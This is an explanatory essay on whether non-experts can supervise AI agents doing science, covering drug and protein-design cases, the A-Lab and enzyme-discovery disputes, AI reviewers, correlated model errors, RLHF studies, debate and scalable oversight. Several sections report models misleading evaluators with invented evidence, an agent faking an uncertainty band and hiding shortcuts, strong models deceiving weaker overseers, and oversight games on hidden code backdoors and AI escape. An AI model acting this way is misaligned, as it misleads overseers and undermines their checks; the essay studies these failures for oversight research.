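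Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, tested five existing drugs on live human liver cells to see whether they might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist had suggested three of them, and Peltz had picked the other two based on his own review of the literature and decades of experience. Neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged liver cells to regenerate.

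The result is striking, but the sample is tiny. If two of the five drugs were going to work and Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, it would have had a 3 in 10 chance of picking both. The result therefore doesn't show that Co-Scientist picks drugs better than Peltz does. The experiment showed which drugs worked in these cells, so Peltz's judgement of the candidates wasn't needed for that. He was still needed to choose the disease and a suitable test, and a drug that works on liver cells in a dish may fail in patients.

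Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, took over more of the work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, suggested drugs that might do this, and analysed the results after people ran the tests. It identified ripasudil, a drug doctors already used for another eye condition. It then proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug worked and analysed those data too.

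Robin chose the experiments and interpreted the results, two jobs an expert would usually do. People carried out the experiments, and specialists on the team could have stepped in if a result looked wrong. The study tested the drug on cells, not patients. It is decent evidence that a model can do these two jobs, but a single success doesn't show how often it would choose a bad experiment or misread a good one.

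Experiments also make mistakes, so how far a positive result can be trusted depends on how often the ideas being tested are right. Suppose a laboratory test gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and for 5% of those that don't. If an agent proposes 1,000 drugs and one in ten works, the test gives 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positive results are right. If only one in a hundred works, the same test gives 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so only 14% are right.

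An expert who discards implausible ideas before the experiment therefore makes its positive results more reliable. A model that ranks ideas well can do the same. The laboratory can also repeat the test on the 58 or so positives, after which about 72% of those that pass again would be right. Repeating the test only helps with false positives that arose by chance. A drug that makes the cells glow for some unrelated reason will pass every time, so someone has to suspect this and run a different test.

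Laboratory tests could do nearly all of the checking when Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 each succeeded with more than 20% of their designs across 15 targets, with little human involvement after a detailed initial prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's estimate that a success rate of 10% to 15% is typical in the field, and says that two outside firms made and tested the designs.

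Most of the designs failed, and on some targets all of them did, but that didn't matter much because the firms could measure which ones attached. A 20% success rate is very useful only when a standard test can identify the successes. The test took weeks, however. Anthropic also expects expert protein designers would get better results with the same models, though it didn't report a comparison.

Laboratory robots may shorten the wait. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration in which an OpenAI model designed experiments, robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Google DeepMind cautions in its essay that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like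 discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says robots are still far from handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### What the A-Lab made

Automating an experiment doesn't guarantee that anyone will interpret it correctly. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab in *Nature*. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations had predicted. The robots fired X-rays at each product, and software identified it from the resulting pattern. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it tried to make.

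*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't made any new materials. The main problem was that the calculations didn't account for disorder. They assumed that each element occupied its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The software had matched their X-ray patterns to the predicted compounds without properly considering the known ones.

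The robots had done the experiment and presumably recorded the pattern correctly. But the software had no basis for rejecting a wrong explanation that fit the pattern. Specialists noticed the error because they knew that these elements tend to mix. The A-Lab team defended its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

This happened several model generations ago, and the A-Lab's weakness was in one piece of analysis software, so the case is weak evidence of what today's agents would conclude from the same patterns. Someone could now instruct an agent to consider disordered alternatives before claiming a new material. Specialists had to discover the problem first, just as Schwartz had to name the cross-checks, but they don't have to be present every time a laboratory checks for it.

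### Did Claude discover an enzyme system?

A more recent dispute, from September 2026, is about what an agent found in data people had already collected. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists turned it into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether agents could also notice such oddities.

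The company's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a regular series of repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review.

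Anthropic calls the system ART. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, notes that the enzyme was already known, so the claimed discovery was the arrangement of the repeats and a partner gene around it.

A program can easily check that the repeats exist, and experiments have shown that they produce small RNA molecules. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the team found these molecules first in data from a 2022 study of a virus that infects bacteria, and again after putting the repeats into *E. coli*. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, and nobody knows what the system does. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and turning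 it into useful knowledge.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the system wasn't new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and that he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says that his group, which calls the systems "jumbotrons", identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, with the help of the same 2022 data. The group hadn't published any of this, but it had discussed the work extensively with Claude and had given Claude drafts of a manuscript and of his dissertation.

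Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre acknowledges that he can't show otherwise. He told CNN that he now finds it more plausible that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) quotes his reasons, which are that the agents received a narrow biological problem and that experts had prepared the dataset.

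Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. This is some evidence for Anthropic's side, as it would count against the idea that someone pointed the agent at the answer during the search. The transcripts can't rule out that something in the model's training made it more likely to look there, or show how much the choice of question and data had already narrowed the search. The Irish Times notes that the scientists did not publish their exact prompts.

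If Claude did find the system independently, Mestre's account reflects well on it. A specialist had thought the same arrangement worth years of study, so the agent's sense of what was interesting matched an expert's, much as Co-Scientist's first guess matched Penadés's result. But the agent checked for novelty by searching the literature, which can't reveal unpublished work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. A supervisor from that circle would have known at once. Anthropic's team included experienced molecular biologists, and they didn't know either, so catching this error apparently depended more on knowing particular people than on general expertise.

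### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

Having a second model review the work costs much less than running an experiment, and it sometimes works well. Abraham Flaxman, an editor at the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*, described one case at an Ai2 event. A researcher used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers, and it flagged an error in one of them that he, and presumably the journal's reviewers, had missed. He investigated, decided that the system was right and asked the journal to retract the paper. He still had to work out whether the criticism was correct, but checking one suspected error is much less work than searching a whole paper for unknown ones.

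In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked models to find 91 errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list, so a user would have had to check about 15 other reports for every listed error. Some of those reports may have identified real mistakes that nobody had recorded, so the true share of false alarms was probably lower than 93.9%.

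Results looked much better later that year. Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. But most were minor, and the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed, since a checker that reports only obvious mistakes can raise very few false alarms and still miss the serious ones.

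The 83% and the 21% therefore measure different things. Someone who wants to replace an expert mainly needs a detection rate, like the 21%, for serious errors and current models. Liu's tests of OSVerify also measured a detection rate, but only for mathematical proofs. In the alphaXiv reviews, rerunning the code exposed errors that reading had missed. Both the tests and the reviews suggest that the design of the check matters at least as much as the model that runs it.

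None of these studies measured what share of the same errors an expert would catch in a realistic amount of time. That share may be low. If the papers went through ordinary peer review, human reviewers had already missed every error in Son and colleagues' collection. This also makes the test unusually hard, since it excludes the errors that people catch before publication.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

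If one AI reviewer misses too much, using several can help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same things.

Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every model, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken idea from the same textbooks. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it misses the invisible 10% and about 11% of the rest. The share that escapes all three is then

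0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10%. Each reviewer looks exactly as good as before when tested alone, but the three together let through more than twelve times as many errors.

A fourth reviewer of the same kind would make almost no difference, because it would have the same blind spots. A different kind of check would help much more, even if it were no better than a model. If rerunning the experiment or asking a person also misses 20% of errors but shares no blind spots with the models, adding that check cuts the share of errors that escape from 10% to 2%.

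Two studies from 2025 suggest that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

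These studies mostly used test questions with fixed answers, which is a different task from reviewing a scientific paper. Some of the agreement may also come from questions whose official answer is wrong. But Schwartz saw the same problem in real research when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms. The evidence therefore supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots, although nobody has a good estimate of how large those blind spots are in science.

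Son and colleagues ran the same models several times on the same papers and found that they rarely caught the same errors twice. A model may therefore find errors on one reading that it missed on another, which makes repeated runs an inexpensive way to catch more of them. Repeated runs can't show how many errors all models miss, because if no model reports an error, the paper may have none or the models may share a blind spot. To find out, researchers need errors that they have planted themselves or that came to light in some other way, such as a failed experiment.

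Models learned much of their science from papers and textbooks that experts wrote, so experts and models are likely to share the misconceptions common in a field. Someone from a neighbouring field might catch these errors. The result of an experiment is less likely to be affected by them, unless the people or programs that interpret it share the same misconceptions.

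## Do errors become harder to spot as models improve, and can a non-expert spot them?

Experiments and AI reviewers catch some of an agent's errors, but someone often still has to read the work and decide whether to rely on it. Karamanis expects this to get harder as models improve. How much that would matter depends on how quickly the reader's detection rate falls compared with the model's error rate.

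### What gets past a supervisor

With an error rate *e* and a detection rate *d*, the errors a supervisor misses make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all the results. If she has no time to correct the errors she catches and discards those results instead, she accepts only 1 − *ed* of the total. The wrong share among the results she accepts is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*)

This ignores false alarms, in which she discards a correct result.

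Suppose a model gets 40% of results wrong and a supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Then 6.25% of the results she accepts are wrong. Suppose a better model gets only 10% wrong, but its errors are subtler and she catches only 50% of them. She now misses five times as large a share of the errors, but slightly fewer of the results she accepts are wrong, about 5.3%. Her detection rate would have to fall below 40% for the accepted results to be less reliable than they were with the weaker model.

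Solving for *d* gives the detection rate she needs to keep the wrong share down to some tolerance *t*:

*d* = (*e* − *t*) / (*e*(1 − *t*))

For a tolerance of 1%, this works out as follows:

| Share of results the model gets wrong | Detection rate she needs |
|---|---|
| 40% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 80.8% |
| 2% | 50.5% |
| 1% or less | 0% |

Once the model's error rate is within the tolerance, a non-expert can accept all its output unread, even if she has become very bad at finding mistakes. The tolerance depends on the use. An error rate of 1% may be fine for choosing which compounds to test next but far too high for setting doses.

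Someone still has to measure the error rate. If a perfect check of 300 randomly chosen results finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce no errors in such a sample less than 5% of the time. If the check catches only 40% of errors, finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 2.5%. A field may therefore need experts to measure an agent's reliability long after it stops needing them to review each result.

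### Is the detection rate falling?

The way companies train models is one reason to expect non-experts to get worse at spotting errors. After a model has learned from text, companies usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

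The best-known test of whether errors become harder to spot is now dated, since it used two small models from 2023. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's output from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

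Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their output. On questions where the model was wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators declined to approve fell in all three set-ups:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward designed for the task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, with a general-purpose reward | 53% | 30% |
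| Programs | 70% | 52% |

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models had misled people. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model's argument could switch from one answer to the other. The trained models' wrong programs were more convoluted, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed.

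The experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The program that scored the answers didn't see the passage at all. Training could therefore reward persuasiveness but had almost no way to reward correctness. When the researchers supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

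They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the part with human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining errors harder to spot. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. The original numbers are probably a poor guide to ordinary training, but they may be a better guide to training on research questions where the raters can't tell what is true, because the flawed code left the scoring program largely unable to tell either.

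People who work with recent models disagree about how hard the models' work is to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. It adds that an agent continuing a project often fails to report earlier shortcuts, partly because the misleading write-ups have convinced it too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by contrast, argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and that they want a model's help mainly because there is so much to read. Both could be right, since a reader might be able to follow every step of an agent's work but still be misled by its summary. Neither essay measures how often reviewers catch errors.

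*EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the judgements wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

These two rates also show why people might stop paying attention as models improve. If the AI were wrong 40% of the time, about three-quarters of such experts' objections would be justified. At an error rate of 10%, only a third would be, and at 2%, more than nine in ten would be false alarms, even with no change in the experts' skill. A supervisor who keeps finding her objections mistaken has good reason to raise fewer.

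Judging teaching is partly a matter of opinion, so the 44% may not carry over to physics or biology. Some of the difficulty of spotting errors probably does, because it comes from how people read. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found, in a small group from a single institution, that fluent writing and citations could hide factual errors from evaluators. Experts can get around this with deliberate tests. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested a system that answers questions about scholarly work, for example by asking questions with one easy part and one very hard part. A layperson could copy the tactic but would struggle to judge the answer to the hard part.

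None of these studies gave the same people the same kind of work from successive generations of models, so they are weak evidence that detection rates are falling. They do show that the rates can be low, even among experts.

### When checking is easier than doing

It takes a lot of trial division to discover that 1,000,009 is not prime. But if someone claims that it equals 293 × 3,413, anyone who can multiply can confirm this in a minute from the factors alone, without knowing how the other person found them or whether that person understands number theory.

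Marking an exam is different, because to know whether an answer deserves seven points out of ten, you have to read it and mark it yourself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them started by grading all the tests by hand and comparing their grades with the AI's. This is a good check, but it uses up most of the time the AI saved, and the participants disliked doing it.

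Some scientific results are easier to check than others. If an agent proposes a molecule that binds to a target, a laboratory can test whether it does. If the agent claims that nobody has published an idea before, someone has to repeat the search and may still miss unpublished work, as Anthropic's biologists apparently did with the enzyme system. Schwartz's wrong formula was between these two in difficulty. He needed hours to confirm that it was wrong, but far less time than a full calculation would have taken.

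A supervisor can sometimes make a hard-to-check answer easy to check by asking for supporting evidence. An agent that says a number is prime can also supply a proof, and one that reports a measurement can supply the code and data. But somebody has to know what to ask for, and checking one part of the work doesn't show that the rest is right. Multiplying 293 by 3,413 confirms that they are factors of 1,000,009, but it doesn't show that factorising that number was a sensible way to answer the original question.

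### Can non-experts supervise with help?

Researchers who expect models to become more capable than their supervisors have tried to develop scalable oversight, methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. They often test these methods in a "sandwich experiment", so called because the model's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains, the non-expert supervises the model using the method, and the expert, who took no part, then grades the outcome. The closer the non-expert's results come to what the expert would have achieved as supervisor, the better the method works.

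In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model about difficult problems gave more correct answers than either people or the model did alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This combines two sources of knowledge without anyone detecting an error, and it helps less as the model becomes able to answer every question the person can.

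Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, which few participants could be expected to know. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions and could consult GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. They knew it was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on exactly three.

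People got 55% right on their own, not much better than guessing, and 71% right after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answer every time.

Each of the 192 participants received one wrong initial answer from the model, and 72 of them (38%) still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model later gave the right answer itself, and another 12 successes resulted from luck, slips, outside help or prior knowledge. The remaining 40 participants exposed a contradiction or worked out the answer from what the model said, so the published counts give a rough detection rate of 21%. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work badly on a model whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

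Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they began. This made them better at resisting its wrong answers but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and had much more time, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 itself. They got 73% right with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. For cases where GPT-4 was wrong, experts had confirmed that at least one item on each list would probably point a non-expert in a useful direction. The participants who received the list may not have known which items mattered.

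GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and a current one would make different mistakes. Using non-experts selectively has given a more hopeful result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. On average, the people were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of the people reached 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

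Help from the AI raised it further, to 91.3%, but only when people saw just the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they trusted it too much. As people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that included more of the AI's opinion made them do worse.

These participants improved on the machine without being specialists in fact-checking or in the subjects of the sentences. They did need a reliable indication of where to look and a source they could understand. Web pages can settle many factual claims, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a new derivation uses the right approximation. Google DeepMind's researchers themselves say that nobody knows how to make confidence scores reliable across open-ended science.

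### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This method, proposed in 2018, rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If a debater hides a mistake, its opponent has a reason to point it out, and the judge has to follow only the disputed step. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single model that may be arguing for the wrong answer.

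Consultancy is closer to ordinary supervision of an agent, and the older evidence on it supports Karamanis. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Because the consultants had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, the study measured how well a strong model could defend a mistake but not how often it would make one.

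People seem to do better with debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, whichever view they started with. The correlation between their final judgements and the facts was still fairly weak after debate, at 0.41, compared with 0.20 after consultancy.

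Researchers often use a weaker AI model in place of a human judge because it is cheaper. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this can give the wrong answer about people. Its main AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79% accuracy after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy, and only the second fall was statistically significant. When the researchers separated judges by their starting beliefs, debate seemed to entrench them:

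| AI judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with mostly correct beliefs | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| Started with mostly mistaken beliefs | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

A supervisor most needs help when she is mistaken, but debate made these judges slightly worse in that case. Human judges did correct themselves, which is a reason to have a person judge, though not necessarily an expert.

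### What happens as the gap grows

Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. The model can become more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor marks 20% of answers wrongly, at random. A model that already understands the subject can learn the pattern behind most of the marks and ignore the exceptions. A mistake the supervisor makes every time is harder to ignore, because it looks like part of the pattern. The method therefore helps more with careless errors than with a misconception shared across a whole field.

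Early research on this, from 2023 and 2024, found student models that outperformed their weaker teachers. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which reviews some of the later work, reports that strong models also deceived their weaker supervisors, and more often as the gap in ability grew. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that weak models can judge stronger ones only until the gap becomes too large.

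Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails. They had models play four games in which one player tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a score of *G* and its opponent has *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

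1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Two players with equal scores each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A model's score in a game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so the same gap in general ability may change the win rate a lot in one game and hardly at all in another.

Engels and colleagues also considered chains of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. They calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability:

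| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate did best because stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters gained little from arguing against each other. The design of the check therefore made a large difference to success rates at the same gap in ability, and those rates fell further as the gap grew.

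In the code game, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their hidden backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models, which goes against the claim that flaws become harder to spot as models improve. The backdoors were fairly simple, though, and often obvious to people.

The overseers were also models, and their opponents were trying to beat them. An agent that makes an honest calculation mistake isn't trying to hide it, so these success rates probably understate how often overseers would catch ordinary scientific errors. The rates are more relevant to the faked uncertainty band in Schwartz's project, where the agent made its work look better than it was.

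A group of specialists may also manage what no single one could. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgements to estimate how accurate a model is on questions beyond any one expert. In the simplest case, each question has *K* possible answers and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong will have chosen that particular answer once in every *K* − 1 times, so

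accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × (share of questions on which the model chose the answer ruled out)

If each question has four options and the model picks the excluded one on 5% of the questions, it is wrong on about 15%. This gives the error rate *e* for the formula at the start without anyone having to know the right answers. The method still requires specialists, and it doesn't identify most individual errors.

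### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from a model helps beginners with practical work in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

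The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with the models did better at growing cells (69% to 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People in that group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

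The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 40% of the people with models to complete the central tasks, compared with 19% of those without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so a moderate benefit remains quite possible but a large one is unlikely.

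The DNA task provides the most useful evidence on supervision. The models frequently suggested wrong sequences and reagents. People who used the models asked for materials sooner than people who didn't, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues think beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, which would fit Karamanis's account. People who used the models more heavily also did no better at growing cells.

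Someone who spots an error can still fail. Participants could have their assembled DNA sequenced every day, with results within 24 hours, so they could find out if they had assembled it incorrectly. They then had to work out which earlier choice had caused the problem. Others may have known what to do but lacked the manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model.

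The trial had no group in which an expert supervised the beginners or used the same models, so it can't show how much an expert would have helped. It also didn't record how often participants recognised bad advice. It does show that most unsupervised beginners using mid-2025 models didn't succeed in the laboratory, even though those models scored highly on written biology tests. However, more than half the beginners with only the internet managed to grow cells, which requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so such skills don't always have to come from a mentor.

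## Where does an expert's judgement come from, and can models acquire it?

Most of the beginners who learned to recognise healthy cells would probably struggle to write down what they looked for. Skill and judgement that people have but haven't put into words is called tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how.

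Some of what a supervisor knows is easy to state. An astronomer who rejects an age of nine billion years for the universe can point to older stars. But when Schwartz was reviewing Claude's calculation, a term containing the logarithm of 3 seemed off to him. When he pressed Claude about it, Claude replied that it had only been masking a problem. Karamanis thinks Schwartz was suspicious because he had worked out many similar terms by hand over the years. Schwartz's suspicion came before he had any argument that the term was wrong, so it is hard to turn into a checklist item.

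Researchers disagree about why people can't state such knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that physics can fully explain how to ride a bicycle, but that nobody can calculate fast enough to use the explanation while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that no set of written rules could capture a skill of this kind, however long the rules were or however fast someone could apply them. Even if that is right, language models might still acquire the skill, provided their examples show it, because they learn from examples without anyone giving them rules.

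Philosophers were arguing about whether machines can acquire expert judgement long before language models existed. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI built from symbols and rules would fail because skill depends on having a body and being in a particular situation. Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, although Davies denied that neural networks could. Collins and Thorne hold that some tacit knowledge belongs to communities rather than individuals. Torrey's remark that specialists avoid relying on a single calibration may be an example. A model can learn such a habit from text only if specialists have written about it.

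### Alice and Bob

Karamanis's essay, *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, uses a story about two first-year PhD students to explain where the instinct comes from. A new professor gives each of them a project that the professor could finish alone in a month or two, and expects it to take them a year. Alice reads papers with a pencil in hand, writes her own code and spends much of the year confused. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, explain the statistics, debug the code and write the article. Each publishes one correct, unremarkable paper, and their weekly meetings with the professor sound the same. But Alice can now look at a plot and know that its overall scale is wrong before she checks, while Bob is still a beginner without the agent.

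Karamanis writes that "the failures are the curriculum." A student who is stuck on an error message has to learn a dozen other things to get past it, and may not find out for years which afternoon of debugging taught something fundamental. If so, nobody can tell in advance which parts of the work are instructive and give only the rest to an agent. Karamanis says his colleagues get solid results from agents because they first learned to do the work themselves.

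The story doesn't clearly support his argument about supervision. He says that if Bob had been in Schwartz's place, the physics paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known, yet Bob's own paper is correct. The professor's feedback may have corrected the agent's mistakes, or the project may have been easy enough for the agent to do alone. In the second case, the story may show that Bob got a poor education, but not that the agent needed an expert.

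### Does AI help stop people learning?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a very short version of the story. In it, 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

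According to Anthropic's summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores varied. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and fixed them on their own, which is close to Karamanis's explanation.

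They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
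| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

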